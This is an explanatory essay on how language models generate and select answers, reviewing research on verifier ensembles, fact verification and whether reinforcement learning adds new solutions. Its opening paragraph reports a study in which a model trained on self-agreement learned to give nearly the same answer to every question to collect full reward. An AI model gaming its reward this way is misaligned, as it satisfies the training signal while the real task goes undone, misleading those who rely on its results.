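In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only agreement among its own answers. They had it write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that matched the majority. At first, accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as when they rewarded correct answers. On one large set of problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which earns the full reward because all 32 solutions agree.

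### Correct answers that the selector misses

The *generation-verification gap* measures how many available correct answers a selector fails to pick. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define it as:

gap = pass@k − share of questions on which the selector picks a correct answer

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of maths, science and general knowledge. The table compares methods for picking one of those answers, with results for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the average over all four tests.

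| Selector | GPQA Diamond | Average | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answer taken | 42.9% | 68.4% | 23.5 |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% | 19.7 |
| One highly rated scoring model | 49.7% | 72.7% | 19.2 |
| Plain average of ten scoring models | 41.3% | 69.1% | 22.8 |
| Self-verification | 43.1% | 68.2% | 23.7 |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of 33 models | 72.1% | 87.7% | 4.2 |
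| Perfect selector (pass@100) | 81.0% | 91.9% | 0 |

The paper reports an average of 66.9% for self-verification, but the four individual results average 68.2%. Either way, self-verification did no better than taking the first answer.

Weaver, the researchers' own method, does so well because it gives more weight to reliable scorers. It estimates their reliability mostly from how often they agree. Suppose scorer 1 accepts a share a₁ of correct answers and b₁ of wrong ones, and scorer 2 accepts a₂ and b₂. If they make their errors independently, then:

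share that both accept = share correct × a₁ × a₂ + share wrong × b₁ × b₂

The left side can be computed without an answer key, and with 33 scorers there are enough such equations to estimate the rates. The researchers needed labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate the share of correct answers.

Suppose half of all answers are correct. Scorer 1 accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while scorer 2 accepts 60% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If scorer 1 accepts an answer and scorer 2 rejects it, a plain vote is tied. The weighted method multiplies the odds, (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.5) = 3.2, which gives the answer a 76% chance of being correct. This calculation assumes that the scorers err independently, which is doubtful because Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that scorers share biases on hard questions.

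This experiment meets all three criteria for separating generation from selection. The scorers use information that the vote doesn't. The researchers changed the selector and kept the candidates the same. The two steps also fail separately. For 8.1% of questions, none of the candidates was correct, and for another 19.7%, a correct candidate lost the majority vote.

The 19.7% probably overstates how badly the vote selects. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, so in 100 attempts a model has many chances to reach the right letter through bad reasoning, and no selector could reliably recognize those lucky guesses as correct.

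### Recognizing a fact before being able to state it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) also uses the term generation-verification gap, but in an almost opposite sense, to mean that a model judges statements more accurately than it produces them. A large gap is then a sign of good verification rather than of poor selection, as it is in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' sense. The paper distinguishes gaps for facts from gaps for computation, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one, and for aesthetic judgment, where people can recognize good writing they couldn't produce.

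To control what the models had learned, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models only on sentences stating these facts. They then tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether a given substance was the cure. The verification score averaged accuracy on true and false suggestions, so a model that always said yes would get 50%.

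In every model, verification improved before generation. When training continued on unrelated facts, generation accuracy collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. In a third experiment, the researchers replaced a fact's answer with a new one in all the training sentences. The models then gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them.

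Generation can therefore change without a matching change in verification. A single store of knowledge could produce this result. Suppose the model associates a disease with each possible cure, some more strongly than others. It states the cure with the strongest association and accepts any cure whose association is strong enough. It could then recognize a correct cure that it wouldn't state, and it could still accept an old answer after the association with a new one became stronger. The verification prompt also contains the candidate answer, while the generation prompt doesn't, so the two tests differ in more than whether the model is generating or verifying.

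The researchers found a similar order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models when they tested them on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For poorly documented events, the models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more coverage they could verify but not state them, and with still more they could do both. For lottery numbers, they never fully reached the last stage.

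### Training one skill and testing the other

If proposing and checking were a single skill, training either should improve both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this on maths with three Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were correct, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Each copy then solved new problems and judged solutions written by a different model.

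| Model size | Problems solved: trained to solve | Problems solved: trained to judge | Judging accuracy: untrained | Judging accuracy: trained to solve | Judging accuracy: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, but learning to solve didn't make the two smaller models comparably good at judging. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's judging barely changed, and the 3-billion-parameter model's got worse. The largest model gained 4.4 points in judging from learning to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to judge, so the asymmetry may disappear in larger models, which the researchers did not test.

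The results for the smaller models imply that generation can improve without verification improving. Still, the two skills are related, since training models to verify also changed how they generate. One possible reason is that a model shown only a problem and a proposed answer may have to solve the problem before it can judge the answer. Another is that a model that has learned to judge can catch mistakes as it writes. When the researchers gave models partial solutions with planted errors, the model trained to judge recovered far more often than the model trained to solve. A model can thus check an answer while writing it, before any selector compares finished answers.

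### Reinforcement learning as repeated selection

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* builds sampling and selection into training. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each against the known solution, and training makes the words of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. A common version, GRPO, gives each answer a weight:

weight = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

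If 2 of 8 answers are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

This training makes models much better at maths and programming on the first attempt. It could do so by adding candidate solutions that the original model (the base model) could not produce, or by improving selection, so that the model more often gives a solution the base model could already produce.

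Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mainly does the second. Their argument has four premises:

1. If a model can solve a problem, at least one of a large number of samples will be correct.
2. Given enough samples, base models solve at least as many problems as the trained models.
3. The trained models' solutions are texts to which the base models already assign a high probability.
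4. If training had added new ways of reasoning, the trained models would solve problems that the base models fail even with many attempts.

They conclude that training makes existing solutions more frequent and does not add new ones.

The evidence for the second premise is extensive. Trained models did better with few samples, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 samples. The same pattern appeared in programming and in maths problems with pictures. During one training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

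Two imaginary problems show how both can happen. A base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from 86% to 50%.

For the third premise, Yue and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds each word of a text easy to predict:

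perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the tokens)

The trained model's solutions had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's solutions. This comparison covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence for the argument than the pass@k results.

The fourth premise is plausible partly because the test can detect an improvement. *Distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@k above the base model's at every number of samples.

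### Lucky guesses

One objection to the first premise is that a model given many samples can succeed by luck. Several of these experiments use the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If someone made 256 random guesses at a problem, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was correct, so a base model could overtake a trained model just by guessing more widely.

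Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On a test of grade-school maths, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and is almost impossible to get right by luck. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the researchers checked only a few AIME problems.

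Another weakness is that "can solve" depends on the number of attempts. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model would write any solution given an astronomical number of samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to practical numbers of samples, up to about a thousand. The limited claim is about how rare a solution was before training, not whether the base model could ever produce it.

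### Changes to a few uncertain words

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with four trained versions of them, token by token, on the same texts. The preferred next token differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The base model was uncertain at these positions, and the trained model's choice was on average about the base model's second choice. The researchers write that no choices came from outside the base model's top five, but their table puts such choices at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

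For each pair, they then had the base model write solutions with its most likely token at every step, except where the trained model disagreed, when they inserted the trained model's choice. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they present as evidence that the few changed tokens cause the improvement. But the result was almost guaranteed, because the procedure produces the same text the trained model would have written on its own. The informative finding is that the two models disagreed on only a small number of tokens.

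Their training method is better evidence. It adjusts the base model only at uncertain positions, using a few hundred of the base model's own solutions and no reinforcement learning. They report that models trained this way matched or outperformed models trained in the usual way.

Part of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model whose answers counted only if they were in a required format. Training raised its score from 5.0% to 17.5%. Steering the base model along the directions that training had strengthened, which mostly concerned formatting, raised the score to 19.2%. In both cases, the share of correct answers in any format changed much less. Longer training did raise that share, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

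Du and colleagues also looked at 29 problems that another Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before that training, it solved all 29, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

### Many likely words can make an unlikely solution

Training that only reranks words the base model already considered can produce whole answers that the base model would almost never sample, because small changes in probability multiply. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions, and at each one the right word is the base model's second choice, with a probability of 20%. The base model makes all ten correctly with a probability of 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If training raises each probability to 80%, the chance becomes 0.8^10, or 11%.

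Every word was among the base model's top choices, and if the other 990 tokens are certain, the whole text has a perplexity of only 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. Yet nobody would have found this solution by sampling the base model a thousand times. Training improved the selection of single words, and in doing so made a new complete solution available in practice. Low perplexity and few changed tokens therefore can't settle the debate, and Yue and colleagues' argument depends mostly on the evidence from pass@k.

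### Borrowing the trained model's decisions

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a few decisions contribute to the improvement from training. Training Qwen3-4B raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. In the main experiment, the base model generated solutions by random sampling, but the researchers inserted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the improvement from training. Unlike the result of Akgül and colleagues' test, this one was not guaranteed, because the base model still sampled the other 96% of tokens.

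They also tried simpler explanations:

- Starting every solution with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%.
- Starting with "Alright" and using the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagreed gave 14.7%, so merely avoiding random draws at those positions doesn't explain most of the gain.
- Inserting "Wait", a word the trained model often writes before checking its work, by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%.
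- Sharpening the base model's preferences brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems. The researchers raised the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power, so that a solution twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

The last result counts against the idea that training only amplifies what the base model already favors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sampling method also produced more solutions that ended in repetition or gave no answer. Still, the tests together suggest that training teaches the model which option to take at particular points.

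In a larger run, the researchers measured how many problems each method solved with more attempts.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage disappears at 256 attempts, which fits Yue and colleagues' second premise. The combination keeps nearly all of the trained model's accuracy on one attempt and solves more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts. Decisions can therefore improve without narrowing the range of solutions. The combination's lead over the base model could still be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval, −0.3 to 10.7 points, includes zero.

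The paper's subtitle calls these "decisions the base model would not make". That is too strong for any single decision, since the base model would sometimes draw the same token, but it would rarely make all of them in one solution. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say their results don't prove that training creates solutions unavailable to the base model.

### From no successes to nearly all

Better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new candidates comes from problems the base model always fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with a newly invented syntax, so that no model could have seen solutions in training. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

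Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because every answer in every group was wrong. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This raised the share of fully correct programs above zero, though it was still below 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model made hardly any progress for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

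Success may have been possible even though all 12,800 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate could have been as high as about 1 in 4,300 without making this result surprising. But an improvement from that rate to success on nearly every attempt is far larger than the trained models in Yue and colleagues' experiments achieved. It contradicts any general claim that base models limit what trained models can do at practical numbers of samples.

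The two sets of results are compatible. Yue and colleagues mostly studied training that rewards correct final answers, which can only strengthen solutions that the model already finds sometimes. Partial credit lets training build a solution from pieces that the model can already produce. Sun and colleagues conclude that training can sharpen old abilities or add new ones, depending on the rewards and the difficulty of the problems. Their trained models did poorly on puzzles that required a qualitatively different approach, so the new abilities were narrow.

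### Choosing a text and choosing a word

A selector that picks from 64 finished solutions can read each one in full, check its arithmetic and use as many forward passes as it needs. The network can score the next word without doing anything similar. Any alternatives it represents at that point are patterns in its activations, with no text to check, and it can compare them only within a fixed number of layers.

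The success of sampling many answers and picking one isn't evidence that a model does the same thing internally. Suppose a model names tennis 1% of the time when asked for a sport. Tennis then has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 answers, and a selector can choose it if it does. But neither its appearance in those answers nor a place on a list of probable tokens shows that the network represented tennis as an option when it answered "Soccer".

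Generating and selecting are separate steps even when the same model does both, because they happen in different runs with different prompts. But a mistaken belief that leads the model to write a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer.

In reinforcement learning, a program outside the network grades finished texts, and training uses those grades to change how the network scores individual words. After training, the model produces the better answer more often without the outside program. It may have learned to compare options where it used to be uncertain, or it may just give the right word a higher score from the start. Either would produce the same improvement in pass@1, and none of these training experiments tested for several competing options in the activations at the positions that changed.
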